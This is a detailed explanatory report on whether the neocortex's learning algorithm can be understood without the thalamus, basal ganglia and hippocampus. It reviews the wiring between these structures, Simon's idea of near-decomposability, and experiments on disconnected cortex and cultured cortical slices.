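# Can the learning algorithm of the neocortex be understood without the thalamus, basal ganglia and hippocampus?

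## The question and the brain parts it concerns

The neocortex, or cortex for short, is the folded, layered outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Sight, hearing, speech, planning and deliberate movement all depend on it. In humans it makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex. The University of Alberta's *Primary Somatosensory and Motor Cortex* puts the flattened area of that sheet at about 2,600 square centimetres, a square roughly half a metre on a side, and its thickness at 2 to 4 millimetres. Some researchers think that the whole sheet runs one general learning algorithm, and that people could work it out and rebuild it in software. Here, "cortical algorithm" means the rules by which the cortex computes its activity from moment to moment and changes its connections with experience.

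The cortex exchanges signals with the thalamus, the basal ganglia and the hippocampus, largely through loops, which are pathways that leave the cortex, run through another structure and return. The learning algorithm may therefore be contained in the cortex, or it may exist only in the combined system. If the cortex contains it, an engineer needs to reconstruct only the cortex and can replace the other structures with almost anything that supplies suitable signals. Otherwise, the engineer also has to reconstruct the other structures and the signals that pass between all of them, and an exact copy of the cortex alone might learn nothing.

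### The parts and their rough jobs

Neurons pass signals to one another through connections called synapses. Plasticity is a lasting change in the strength of a synapse. Most of the neocortex has six layers of neurons, and anatomists divide it into areas with different main functions. For example, the visual areas at the back of the head do much of the processing needed to recognize a friend's face in a crowd.

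The thalamus is a pair of egg-shaped masses of neurons near the centre of the brain. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through it on their way to the cortex (smell has a more direct route). *The Functional Organization of Perception and Movement*, a textbook chapter, describes how touch signals travel through a series of relays up to the cortex, and how the resulting motor commands travel down to the spinal cord. "Relay" is a poor description of some of the thalamus, though. Its higher-order nuclei, such as the pulvinar and the mediodorsal nucleus, get their main driving input from the cortex itself, so they don't pass on new sensory information.

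The basal ganglia are a group of neuron clusters deep inside each hemisphere. Their input structure, the striatum, receives fibres from nearly all of the cortex, and much of their output returns to the cortex through the thalamus. The basal ganglia help to select actions and build habits. For example, a driver who sets out for the shops on a Saturday but turns towards the office is probably following such a habit.

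The hippocampus, a curled ridge on the inner side of each temporal lobe, quickly stores particular events, such as where one parked this morning. *The Forebrain*, a 2019 guide to the neuroscience literature for AI researchers, gives the example of an animal that meets an unfamiliar stinging insect. The animal needs to use what it learned at once, long before the cortex could learn it through slow changes. The cortex later comes to support some memories that need the hippocampus at first, a process called consolidation.

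Dopamine is a chemical and not a structure. Small groups of neurons in the midbrain release it over wide territories, most densely in the striatum and more thinly in the cortex. The standard account links it to reward prediction error, the difference between the reward that an animal receives or newly expects and the reward it expected before. In its simplest form:

δ = r + V_new − V_old

Here r is the reward just received, V_old is the reward expected a moment ago, and V_new is the reward expected from now on. Suppose a diner expects a dessert worth 2 and the waiter announces one worth 5. The diner hasn't eaten anything yet, so r is 0 and the error is 0 + 5 − 2 = 3. When the dessert arrives as announced, the error is 5 + 0 − 5 = 0. A signal like this can show that things have gone better than expected, but not which of the learner's many connections deserve the credit.

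### The rule and what the rule produces

Much of the hope of rebuilding the cortex rests on a distinction that is easy to lose. A learning rule can be short. One of the oldest candidates strengthens a synapse whenever the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

Δw = η · x · y

The change in strength Δw is the product of the activity x of the sending neuron, the activity y of the receiving neuron and a small constant η that sets the speed. Over forty years of a person's life, this short formula would set an enormous number of individual strengths, which together hold that person's French, sense of direction and opinions of other people. Researchers don't need to read off those strengths to recover the rule.

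Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, relies on this point in his essay *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised January 2026). He expects the learning algorithm to be far easier to reverse-engineer than the trained contents. In his view, the genome supplies the cortex with a learning algorithm, an inference algorithm (which determines the current output), a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns, while useful content comes only from experience. Psychologists who believe in innate cognitive modules, such as Steven Pinker, would reject the claim about content. If they are right, someone who recovered the learning algorithm would still be missing much of what makes a cortex work.

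Learning also differs from operation. Reading a street sign takes a fraction of a second and uses the connections between neurons as they are, while learning the Greek alphabet takes days and changes them. Both happen in the same tissue, often at the same time, but another structure could matter a great deal for one and hardly at all for the other. Only learning poses the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which connections should change, and in which direction, to improve the result.

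### One circuit, repeated

The idea of a single cortical algorithm goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, an American neurophysiologist. In the 1950s he pushed fine electrodes into the area of cortex that handles touch. When an electrode went straight down through the layers, the neurons all responded to the same patch of skin and the same kind of touch. When it moved sideways, the responses stayed alike for 200 to 500 micrometres and then changed abruptly (Mountcastle 1988, *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex*). He called these vertical groups of neurons columns. In 1978 he generalized from them to the whole cortex, writing that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex" (quoted in The Information Philosopher, *Vernon Mountcastle*). He proposed that modules everywhere in the cortex process their inputs in much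 the same way, and that areas do different jobs mainly because they have different connections to the outside.

If the cortex repeats a single module, whatever researchers learn about that module could apply to the whole cortex, as *Is the cerebral cortex modular* (1990) explains. The same article expresses doubt that such a module exists. Douglas and Martin (2004), in *Neuronal Circuits of the Neocortex*, report that excitatory neurons have the same basic layered organization wherever researchers have looked. However, motor cortex lacks layer 4 and has a relatively thin layer 3, as Shipp (2005) points out in *The importance of being agranular*, and those are the two layers that chiefly carry signals up through the sensory areas. Byrnes treats such differences as different settings of one algorithm. That is possible, but a shared layout is only indirect evidence for a shared learning rule,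 since two circuits with the same wiring could change their synapses under different conditions.

Mountcastle claimed less than his later readers did. He wrote about a common processing function. Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who writes on brain theory, extended this to a common "algorithm" in a 2004 book, as The Information Philosopher notes. Mountcastle also did not think that the repeated circuit made the cortex self-sufficient. His 1988 chapter holds that modules resemble each other within a major brain structure but differ between structures, and that precise connections join modules in distant structures into "distributed systems". He left open how far perception and other higher functions are located in any one structure. He repeated the point about similarity in *The columnar organization of the neocortex* (1997).

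So the cortex could be uniform and still useless without the thalamus. Uniformity would leave one circuit with settings to explain inside the cortex, instead of perhaps two hundred areas, but it wouldn't show whether the circuit's learning rule is complete without outside help. The word "neocortex" can also obscure this question, because some writers use it to cover more than the cortex. In an earlier post, *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes attributed one generic learning algorithm to the neocortex, but his "neocortex subsystem" also included the hippocampus and parts of the thalamus and basal ganglia. He reasoned that they help with the neocortex's calculations. His confidence was therefore about the whole subsystem, not the cortical sheet alone.

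### Three kinds of dependence

"The cortex needs the thalamus" can mean several things, with very different consequences for anyone who wants to rebuild the cortex. Neuroscience has no settled terms for these meanings, so this report uses three working labels, illustrated with an artificial network that learns to recognize cups.

The cortex has an *input dependence* on another structure if that structure only sends it data or a training signal, and any source with the same content could replace it. For example, suppose an artificial neural network gets pictures from a camera and correct answers from a person. Replacing the camera with a disk that holds the same pictures would change neither what the network outputs nor what it learns.

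After each training picture, a separate program called the optimizer works out how much each connection contributed to the error and adjusts it. If the optimizer is deleted once training is finished, the network still recognizes cups as well as before, but it can't learn to recognize teapots. Similarly, the cortex has a *learning dependence* on another structure if that structure helps compute how cortical connections change.

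The network also has a middle layer through which every picture passes. Deleting that layer makes the next answer nonsense. Likewise, the cortex has an *operating dependence* on another structure if its moment-to-moment computation runs through that structure. Operating dependence usually comes with learning dependence, because an optimizer cannot properly correct a computation while part of it is missing.

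It can be hard to tell whether a structure only supplies a training signal or takes part in the learning computation. A recording could in principle replace any signal, so a signal counts as replaceable here only if an engineer can specify its content without rebuilding the structure that sends it. The answer "cup", supplied by a person, is replaceable in this sense. The optimizer's corrections are not, because the right correction for each connection depends on the network's activity and current connection strengths, so nobody could record the corrections in advance. Reward prediction error is a borderline case, since it is a single number but its value depends on expectations that some part of the brain had to learn first. Even if a structure only supplies input, anyone who leaves it out must still provide its signal some other way.

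The same structure can also play different roles for different parts of the cortex. The thalamus might only carry input to the visual cortex but act as a middle layer in the prefrontal cortex's network.

### When parts can be studied apart

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, gave the general condition under which it makes sense to study a part by itself. In a system that is "nearly decomposable", interactions within the parts are much stronger or faster than interactions between them. Simon (1962), in *The architecture of complexity*, explains it with a building. The outer walls insulate perfectly, the walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions that insulate badly divide each room into cubicles. If T_i is the temperature of cubicle i, and r_ij measures how easily heat flows between cubicles i and j, the temperatures follow

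dT_i/dt = Σ_j r_ij (T_j − T_i)

when all the cubicles have the same heat capacity. Put the coefficients r_ij in a grid, with cubicles of the same room next to each other. The large numbers then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room, and everything outside the blocks is close to zero.

In an invented example, two rooms have two cubicles each, with a coefficient of 1 per hour across the partition inside each room and 0.01 per hour across the one stretch of wall that joins the rooms. The temperature difference inside a room fades with a time constant of about half an hour, and the difference between the rooms with one of about 100 hours. Someone studying one room for an afternoon can ignore the other, but over a month they need to know the other room's average temperature, though not the temperature of each cubicle. This illustrates Simon's two general results, that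 each part behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in an aggregate way in the long run.

Both results carry over to the cortex, at least as an analogy. The first would not hold under operating dependence, because another structure would be shaping cortical activity within a fraction of a second. The second matters more for learning, which is slow. If the cortex receives only a single broadcast number from outside, such as a reward prediction error, that number is an aggregate, and researchers could study the cortical learning rule while taking it as given. They could not study the rule this way if the cortex receives detailed instructions for particular synapses.

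Simon illustrates how much work near-decomposability saves with another example, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar who can test only complete combinations will need about fifty billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the burglar will need only about five hundred. Similarly, if researchers can test a theory of the cortex on the cortex alone, they can check it without first having correct theories of the other brain parts.

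There are two reasons for caution. Unlike cubicles, neurons respond in all-or-nothing pulses, so a sparse connection can have a large effect. Thalamic fibres supply only a small share of the synapses on neurons in the visual cortex but largely determine what those neurons respond to, so counting fibres will not show how strongly two structures interact. Simon also worried that complex systems without this structure might largely escape human understanding. If so, past successes in studying parts in isolation partly reflect which systems people can study.

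### What would count as evidence

The clearest evidence that the cortex depends on a structure only for input comes from successfully replacing that input. An experimenter disconnects the structure, gives the cortex an artificial signal with the same content, and finds that the cortex responds and learns as before. Full replacements are rare because few laboratories can imitate the natural signal well. Weaker evidence comes from experiments in which the cortex keeps changing its connections in an orderly way without the structure, while receiving only crude stimulation.

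Testing for learning dependence requires attention to when the experimenter interferes with the structure. Suppose animals fail to improve when an experimenter silences the structure during practice, but animals that have already mastered the task perform normally without it. The structure then contributes to learning the skill but not to performing it. The experiment still has to rule out the possibility that the structure only supplies a training signal. If a brief pulse of dopamine at the right moment restores learning, the animals may have needed only that signal and not the structure that normally computes it.

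Operating dependence predicts that a trained animal's performance will drop as soon as the structure is silenced and recover when its activity returns. This would happen whether the structure takes part in the computation or only supplies the steady background excitation that cortical neurons may need to fire at all. Restoring the excitation without its natural pattern can distinguish these possibilities. If performance recovers, the structure was only supplying excitation, but if recovery requires the natural pattern, the structure was part of the computation.

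The effects of permanent damage are harder to interpret, because other circuits may have taken over the task by the time an animal is tested a month later and performs well. Sudden silencing leaves no time for that, but it can also disrupt regions that would have worked without the missing input if they had had a few days to adjust.

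## What the wiring between cortex and the other structures shows

A structure can take part in a cortical computation only if its signals reach the cortex. Anatomists map the wiring by injecting a tracer, such as a dye or a modified virus, into a small patch of brain. Some tracers travel forward along axons, the output fibres of neurons, and show where the patch sends its signals. Others travel backward and show which neurons send signals to the patch. The maps show which connections exist, but reveal much less about how strongly each one affects the neurons it reaches.

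### From the cortex to the thalamus and back

Only cells in layers 5 and 6 of the cortex send fibres to the thalamus, according to Usrey and Sherman (2019). Layer 6 sends them to every thalamic nucleus, and layer 5 only to the higher-order nuclei.

Hearing gives a simple example of the layer 6 loop. Signals from the ear reach a first-order nucleus, a thalamic nucleus whose main input comes from below the cortex, and then travel to the middle layers of the primary auditory cortex. Layer 6 cells in that patch of cortex send fibres back to the part of the nucleus that supplied the signal, so cells tuned to high notes connect with other cells tuned to high notes. The fibres also branch into the thalamic reticular nucleus, a thin shell of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, which inhibits the first-order nucleus. Layer 6 therefore excites the thalamus directly and inhibits it indirectly. *Corticothalamic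 Pathways in Auditory Processing* (Antunes and Malmierca, 2021) describes an experiment in brain slices in which slow layer 6 activity mainly suppressed thalamic cells and faster activity made them more excitable.

Far more fibres run from cortex to thalamus than from thalamus to cortex. *Thalamic neuromodulation and its implications for executive networks* estimates that about 30 to 50 per cent of the pyramidal cells (the main excitatory cells of the cortex) in layer 6 project to the thalamus. From these numbers alone, one might conclude that the thalamus mostly passes on what the cortex sends it.

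The neuroscientists S. Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery reached a different conclusion by dividing inputs into two classes, drivers and modulators. Sherman's *Functioning of Circuits Connecting Thalamus and Cortex* defines a driver as an input that carries the main information from one cell to the next, and a modulator as an input that changes how the driver inputs work. The drivers of the thalamic nucleus for vision come from the retina, and they determine which spot in the visual field each cell in the nucleus responds to. The modulating fibres from layer 6 can make that response stronger or weaker, but they don't move the spot.

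Antunes and Malmierca tested something close to this in anaesthetized rats. They cooled the auditory cortex until it stopped working and recorded from neurons in the auditory thalamus, many of which respond less and less to a repeated tone but still respond well to a rare one. During cooling, some thalamic neurons fired more and others less, but their preference for rare tones hardly changed. This would be expected if the cortex only adjusts how strongly thalamic neurons respond, although cooling silences all the cortical layers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of layer 6.

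Layer 5 fibres act as drivers. They end in large terminals close to the thalamic neuron's cell body and can make the neuron fire. *Cortical layer with no known function* notes that they give off no branches to the inhibitory shell. Many of the fibres are side branches of axons that continue to the brainstem or spinal cord, so the thalamus gets a copy of a message the cortex is sending towards the muscles.

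The division is less clear at the bottom of layer 6. Antunes and Malmierca describe cells there, in layer 6b, that seem to drive higher-order nuclei without getting a matching projection back. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) instead treats all of layer 6's output to the thalamus as modulatory. An engineer copying the circuit would have to choose between these readings.

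The fibres that return from the thalamus to the cortex also come in two types, core and matrix. *Sleep spindles in primates* describes a circuit in which core cells project to a small area in the middle layers of cortex and get feedback from layer 6, while matrix cells project widely to the upper layers and get input from layer 5. A core projection is precise enough to deliver a detail, such as an edge at one point in the visual field, to a particular place in the cortex. A matrix projection looks better suited to a signal that many columns can use at once, perhaps how alert the animal is. Such a broad signal would be easier to replace with an artificial one. However, the two systems connect with each other, and some thalamic cells have features of both, so nobody can sort every returning fibre by whether it carries details or a broad signal.

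### From one cortical area to another through the thalamus

Layer 5 drives the higher-order nuclei, and these nuclei project to the cortex, so one cortical area can reach another through the thalamus. Researchers first demonstrated this transthalamic route in the part of the mouse brain that deals with touch. The primary touch area sends layer 5 fibres to a higher-order nucleus called POm, which projects to the secondary touch area. Koster and Mo (2026), in *The role of transthalamic pathways in perception*, report that both connections are drivers. In the opposite direction, from the secondary area through POm to the primary one, the first connection is a driver and the second is only a modulator.

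"Loop" is therefore a loose word for some of this wiring. Rockland (2021), in *A Closer Look at Corticothalamic "Loops"*, calls it a convenient description. The layer 6 pathway does return to where it started, but the transthalamic route leads onwards. That puts the higher-order thalamus in much the same position as the middle layer of the cup-recognizing network. An important difference is that the cortex also has direct fibres from the primary to the secondary area, so signals can bypass the thalamus.

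An engineer probably can't leave out the longer route without losing information, because the two routes seem to carry different signals. Koster and Mo point out that they start from largely separate groups of layer 5 cells. *Visual intracortical and transthalamic pathways carry distinct information to cortical areas* (Blot and colleagues, 2021) compared the routes in the mouse visual system. The direct fibres from the primary visual cortex carried mostly visual signals. The thalamic fibres to the same targets also carried information about the animal's movement, because their cells combine input from the primary visual cortex with input from many other regions.

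This shows that the thalamus supplies something the direct fibres lack. It is weaker evidence that the thalamus computes anything difficult, since the mixture could be little more than a sum of the inputs. Hawkins and colleagues propose that the thalamus converts the orientation of what a sensor picks up into the coordinates of a learned object, but the wiring is also compatible with simpler computations.

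Most cells in the higher-order thalamic nuclei branch to several cortical areas, and perhaps fewer than 20 per cent project to only one. Electron microscope images suggest that a single POm cell can drive one area and modulate another. In awake animals, experimenters have so far manipulated only one half of the route at a time. Blocking the fibres from layer 5 to POm, for example, may also affect POm cells that project to the striatum or the amygdala (a group of nuclei involved in emotion), and any change in behaviour might come from those projections.

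### The loops through the basal ganglia

The striatum receives input from nearly the whole cortex and projects to the globus pallidus and part of the substantia nigra. These project to the thalamus, which projects back to the cortex. *Refocusing neuroscience* stresses that the striatum doesn't send fibres straight back to the cortical areas that feed it. Silencing the relevant part of the thalamus in an experiment therefore also cuts the basal ganglia's main route to the cortex.

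Two pathways lead through the basal ganglia. Cortical fibres excite the striatum, but the neurons in the striatum, the pallidum and this part of the substantia nigra inhibit their targets, so the overall effect depends on how many inhibitory steps there are. Writing +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, the effect of the cortex on the thalamus is

direct pathway (striatum → substantia nigra → thalamus): (+1)(−1)(−1) = +1

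indirect pathway (striatum → outer pallidum → substantia nigra → thalamus): (+1)(−1)(−1)(−1) = −1

The substantia nigra normally inhibits the thalamus. The direct pathway reduces this inhibition, and the indirect pathway increases it. This simple account leaves out several side routes, including some that bypass the striatum.

In *Parallel Organization of Functionally Segregated Circuits Linking Basal Ganglia and Cortex*, Alexander, DeLong and Strick (1986) described at least five circuits that run side by side from the cortex through the basal ganglia and back to the cortex. Until the 1980s, many researchers had thought that the basal ganglia funnelled signals from the whole cortex into the motor cortex. One of the five circuits deals with body movement and one with eye movements. The others return to three frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal, lateral orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate.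 Each circuit collects fibres from several cortical areas with related functions and returns to one of them. The movement circuit, for example, starts in four areas, including the motor cortex, the touch cortex and the supplementary motor area. It returns to the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements, so the loop is closed only for that area.

Alexander and colleagues pieced these circuits together from studies of individual links, mostly in monkeys. Foster, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network*, later tested whether a loop closes. They put a light-sensitive protein into the thalamic axons of the mouth circuit and marked the cortical neurons that project to the mouth region of the striatum. When they shone light on brain slices, 9 of 13 marked neurons responded. So the thalamus can send signals back to the same cortical cells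 that send signals into the loop, at least in a slice.

The pathway narrows between the striatum and the thalamus. Foster and colleagues worked with 29 domains in the striatum, regions that each get a distinct set of cortical inputs. They found 14 domains in the substantia nigra and six in each of the two thalamic nuclei they examined. This narrowing is mainly on the direct pathway. The outer pallidum, on the indirect pathway, has 36 domains, most of which get input from only one or two striatal domains. In a small physiological test, the researchers stimulated axons from one striatal domain and recorded from neurons that receive input from another. All six neurons in the substantia nigra responded, but only one of six in the outer pallidum did.

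A return path this narrow could hardly carry a separate correction for every cortical synapse, but it could carry a signal about which action to favour. This is a weak argument for studying cortical learning with the basal ganglia's contribution taken as given, because each domain contains many neurons, so six domains can carry far more than six numbers. The number of domains also depends partly on the settings of the software that grouped the data. Foster and colleagues divided the front half of the substantia nigra into ten domains, for example, but acknowledged that six might be just as valid.

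Researchers also disagree about how many loops there are and how separate they are. *Computational models of basal-ganglia pathway functions* cites an estimate of around 20,000 for the human frontal cortex alone, far more than five. Haber (2003) describes connections in primates that could carry information between circuits, for instance from emotion circuits to movement circuits. Some cortical areas that send signals to the basal ganglia may also receive none back. Anatomists have traced a return path to one visual area in the temporal lobe, but *The visual corticostriatal loop through the tail of the caudate* treats it as an open question whether every contributing area has one. An area without a return path could still depend on the basal ganglia indirectly, through other cortical areas or through dopamine.

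### The hippocampus and Swanson's scheme

The hippocampus has a more compact connection with the neocortex, mostly through the entorhinal cortex, a strip of tissue next to the hippocampus. When someone parks a car, many cortical areas send the entorhinal cortex signals about the sight of the street and the sound of the traffic. Its upper layers send these signals into the hippocampus, where they pass through several groups of neurons in turn. The output returns mainly to the deeper layers of the entorhinal cortex and spreads from there to the rest of the cortex.

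Of the three structures, the hippocampus therefore looks the easiest to separate from the cortex on a wiring diagram. One could draw a boundary at the entorhinal cortex and specify what crosses it. This would be much harder for the thalamus, which connects to every cortical area. But even with a single gateway, the fibres returning from the hippocampus could carry detailed patterns for the cortex to learn from.

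The hippocampus also projects away from the neocortex, to a region called the septum. Byrnes's *Big picture of phasic dopamine* summarizes a scheme by the neuroanatomist Larry Swanson that covers this and similar pathways. The scheme divides the whole cerebral hemisphere into cortex-like, striatum-like and pallidum-like parts. The neocortex is paired with the familiar striatum and pallidum. The hippocampus counts as cortex-like, with the lateral septum as its striatum and the medial septum as its pallidum. In the amygdala, the basolateral part is cortex-like, while the central part is striatum-like and projects to a pallidum-like region called the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis.

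If Swanson is right, it is misleading to list the neocortex, basal ganglia and hippocampus as separate parts, because the hippocampus has its own version of the basal ganglia. Alexander and colleagues suggested that their five circuits perform similar operations at corresponding stages, so that understanding one would help with the others. Under Swanson's scheme, the same might be true across the entire hemisphere.

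But a shared layout is indirect evidence for shared learning rules, as it was for cortical columns. Byrnes himself expects only a "family resemblance" between the types of cortex, partly because the neocortex has more layers than the hippocampus. In 2023 he added a warning that his post contains important errors, mostly about how his larger theory maps onto the anatomy.

### The shallow brain hypothesis

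*How deep is the brain?* (Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru, 2023) argues that the usual textbook picture of the cortex as a hierarchy is incomplete, because every cortical area, high or low, also exchanges signals directly with structures below the cortex. In the textbook picture, the primary visual cortex detects edges, later areas detect shapes and faces, and the highest areas select actions. The paper proposes the shallow brain hypothesis, in which the cortex works as a hierarchy and, at the same time, as one very wide layer whose parts all send signals to the subcortical centres in parallel.

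Suzuki and colleagues' main example is the control of eye movements. The primary visual cortex, the parietal cortex and the frontal eye field all have two-way connections with the thalamus, and all three project to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to move the eyes. The primary visual cortex can therefore influence where the eyes go without the sequence that the hierarchical view describes, in which signals pass through the parietal cortex to the frontal eye field, which directs the gaze. They also cite experiments in which layer 5 cells that project out of the cortex from primary sensory areas were necessary for simple tasks, such as detecting the movement of a whisker.

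This is good evidence against a strict hierarchy in which only the top level produces output. It bears less directly on whether the cortex contains its own learning algorithm. An output from the visual cortex to the midbrain makes the midbrain depend on the cortex, but the cortex could compute that output by itself. The inputs to the cortex are more relevant to this question. Suzuki and colleagues argue that higher-order thalamic nuclei can couple and decouple cortical columns, and so select which ones contribute at a given moment. If so, the cortex depends on the thalamus to operate, and a model of the cortex alone would omit the mechanism that selects the columns.

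The hypothesis is more modest about learning than its name suggests. Suzuki and colleagues accept that the cortical hierarchy is useful for building up abstract features. They point out that the whole cortex is a single layer of input to the striatum, so an animal could in principle learn from rewards by changing only the synapses between cortex and striatum. This would avoid the problem of assigning credit through many cortical levels. They acknowledge that it would not explain how the cortex learned to represent a whisker or a face. They also predict that disrupting particular loops between thalamus and cortex may impair learning even if the direct cortical connections stay intact, which would suggest that the thalamus does more than supply the cortex with input.

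The machine-learning part of their case is weak. They note that some shallow networks perform about as well as deep ones on standard tests such as recognizing handwritten digits. That task is easy by current standards, so success at it is little evidence that a shallow system could handle harder ones.

### Why connections don't settle where the computation happens

There is also a strong anatomical argument for studying the cortex alone. Most synapses on cortical neurons come from other cortical neurons, both nearby and in distant areas. Someone who drew Simon's grid of interactions using synapse counts would find most of the large numbers inside the cortical block.

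The trouble, as with the thalamic fibres to the visual cortex, is that a count leaves out the strength of each synapse and how often many of them are active together. As a rough approximation,

excitation = number of synapses × strength of each × fraction active at the same moment

How much the thalamus excites a cortical neuron depends on the strength and activity of its synapses as well as their number. A hypothetical neuron might have 9,000 cortical synapses of strength 1, of which 1 per cent are active at a given moment. They supply 9,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 90 units of excitation. The neuron also has 1,000 thalamic synapses of strength 2, and a flash of light activates 20 per cent of them together, which gives 1,000 × 2 × 0.2 = 400 units. The thalamus then supplies over 80 per cent of the excitation through a tenth of the synapses. If the person shuts their eyes and thinks about something else,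 the thalamic fibres fall nearly silent and the cortical synapses supply most of the excitation.

A loop between cortex and another structure doesn't show whether cortex can work without that structure. A computer that sends letters to a printer and gets a signal back when each page is finished has a closed loop with the printer, but it can still write letters with the printer unplugged. A computer that keeps half of its working memory in a separate box, and reads from it at every step, also has a closed loop, but it stops as soon as the box is unplugged. Telling these cases apart requires disconnecting the device or recording the signals that pass along the cable. A map of axons also doesn't show which synapses change with experience or what makes them change.

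Because the cortex and basal ganglia are connected in a loop, the wiring also doesn't show whether the basal ganglia choose a movement and pass it to the cortex or the reverse. Alexander and colleagues report recordings from monkeys that moved in response to a cue, in which neurons in the striatum and pallidum began to fire after those in the motor areas of the cortex. The basal ganglia are therefore unlikely to start movements of that kind, although they could still affect the speed and size of these movements. They might play a larger part in movements that the animal starts without a cue.

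## Experiments on cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Cutting the loops between the cortex and the rest of the brain is a more direct test of the cortex's independence than tracing them. Surgeons have cut them in patients, and experimenters have cut them in animals. Other laboratories keep slices of cortex alive in a dish or grow cortical neurons from stem cells. If the cortical algorithm is complete without the loops, at least part of it should keep running in such tissue. But the tissue may also fail to learn because it is injured, immature or in a state like sleep, which would be poor evidence that the algorithm needs the loops.

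### Slabs and disconnected hemispheres

In the simplest experiment, a surgeon cuts around and underneath a piece of an animal's cortex and leaves it in place. This slab has no nerve connections to the rest of the brain, but its neurons stay active. *Common resting brain dynamics indicate a possible mechanism underlying zolpidem response* gives the typical main rhythm of a slab as about 1 cycle per second, compared with 8 to 12 in intact, awake cortex. The typical voltage inside its neurons is about −70 millivolts, compared with −65 to −55. A neuron fires when this voltage rises far enough, so neurons in a slab are usually further from firing.

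Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* that small slabs show long silences between bursts of activity, while larger ones produce continuous slow waves. The cortex can therefore generate organized activity without other brain structures, but this activity resembles that of deep sleep.

Some of the activity in a slab of isolated cortex is a reaction to the injury of cutting it. *Age dependency of trauma-induced neocortical epileptogenesis* describes experiments on anaesthetized cats in which a cut severed many of the fibres beneath an area of cortex. Three or four hours later, slow waves had fully or partly recovered in 30 per cent of the cats, while in the other 70 per cent the slow rhythm repeatedly turned into seizure-like discharges. Recording too late can also hide the effect of losing the thalamus.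 *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* reports that when experimenters inactivated the thalamus in cats, the cortical rhythm was still slower than normal after 12 hours but had recovered its frequency within 30 hours. An earlier team that waited two days before recording had concluded that removing the thalamus made no difference.

The best human evidence comes from hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy in children. The surgeon cuts the fibres that join the diseased cortex to the brainstem, basal ganglia, thalamus and opposite hemisphere, but leaves the cortex in the skull with its blood supply. Colombo and colleagues compared scalp recordings from ten awake patients before the operation and 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven patients and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three.

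The researchers measured how quickly electrical power falls as frequency rises. The power P at frequency f roughly follows

P(f) = A · f^β

where A sets the overall level and β, the spectral exponent, is negative. If β is −2, the power at 10 cycles per second is a hundredth of the power at 1 cycle per second. If β is −3, it is a thousandth. A more negative exponent means that slow waves dominate more, as they do in deep sleep and under anaesthesia.

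After surgery, the exponent became more negative in the disconnected cortex of all ten patients. The average change was about twice the standard deviation of the changes across patients (t = 6.46, so 6.46/√10 ≈ 2.0). Compared with recordings from 44 healthy children, the disconnected cortex fell between the two deepest stages of non-dreaming sleep, while the opposite hemisphere looked awake. That hemisphere had also lost its fibres from the other side of the brain, yet its activity didn't slow significantly. The slowing therefore probably comes from the loss of signals from below the cortex rather than from other cortex.

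It is harder to tell which of those signals matters, because the operation removes the thalamus's messages and the brainstem's arousing chemicals together. Slow waves also appear in ordinary sleep, when the arousing chemicals decline but the cortex still has all its loops. So the slow waves in isolated cortex might mean only that nothing is arousing it. That would be an input dependence, since a drug or an electrical stimulator might arouse the cortex instead.

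The thalamus does affect the details of the rhythm. The disconnected cortex had no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during sleep, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than in normal sleep. *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential* reports a similar effect in brain slices containing both cortex and thalamus, where cutting the fibres between the two made active periods in the cortex less frequent.

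The ten patients' cortex was already diseased before the operation, and its exponent was slightly abnormal. More importantly, the recordings don't test learning, because researchers can't show a disconnected hemisphere anything or see it respond. Smell may be an exception, since the fibres from the olfactory bulb survive in some patients. Colombo and colleagues suggest testing whether the isolated cortex still distinguishes familiar odours from unfamiliar ones. If it came to treat a new odour as familiar, it would have learned something without a thalamus.

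### Slices that learn an interval

A slice of cortex in a dish is easier to teach, because the experimenter controls all its input. In *Ex vivo cortical circuits learn to predict and spontaneously replay temporal patterns*, Liu and Buonomano (2025) took slices 0.4 millimetres thick from mice about a week old and kept the slices alive for three to four weeks. Such slices keep much of the cortex's local wiring. The researchers used modified viruses to make one sparse group of neurons fire in response to red light and another in response to blue.

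They then exposed each slice to the same pattern of flashes every 20 seconds for about a day, about 4,300 times in total. Red pulses lasted 440 milliseconds, and a shorter train of blue pulses began either 10 or 370 milliseconds after the red. The two groups of slices, one for each interval, came from the same litters, shared an incubator and received the same amount of light, so the interval was the only planned difference between them.

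The researchers then switched on the red light alone. Neurons typically peaked after about 203 milliseconds in the short-interval slices (30 neurons) and about 648 milliseconds in the long-interval slices (35 neurons). The late response began at about the time the blue light used to come on, but peaked well after the blue light would have ended. The slices also produced the trained pattern spontaneously, with no light on. In these bursts, the peaks came after about 54 milliseconds in the short-interval slices (24 neurons) and 462 milliseconds in the long-interval slices (21 neurons).

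Seven of the 28 neurons tested for prediction errors responded more strongly when the blue light did not come than when it did. These responses appeared in tissue that had no higher cortical areas, thalamus, striatum or hippocampus, although many theories hold that prediction errors require messages from higher cortical areas.

This is strong evidence that local cortical circuits can change with experience in an orderly way on their own. The lamps replaced the natural input, and the results were consistent across seven batches of slices over a year, although neurons in the same slice aren't fully independent samples because they share a history. The evidence for how the circuits changed is weaker. Connections from red-sensitive neurons to their neighbours were stronger than those in the other direction, but this comparison used only 5 connections one way and 7 the other. Stronger excitation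 alone also wouldn't explain why the response is delayed by several hundred milliseconds, and Liu and Buonomano suspect that inhibitory synapses change as well.

The task is also much easier than most of what an animal learns. No response was better than any other, so learning did not require identifying which connections had led to success. A rule that picks up regular sequences could be enough for this task, and it might be only one component of the cortical algorithm. Liu and Buonomano leave open whether cortex in a living animal learns intervals without help from other areas.

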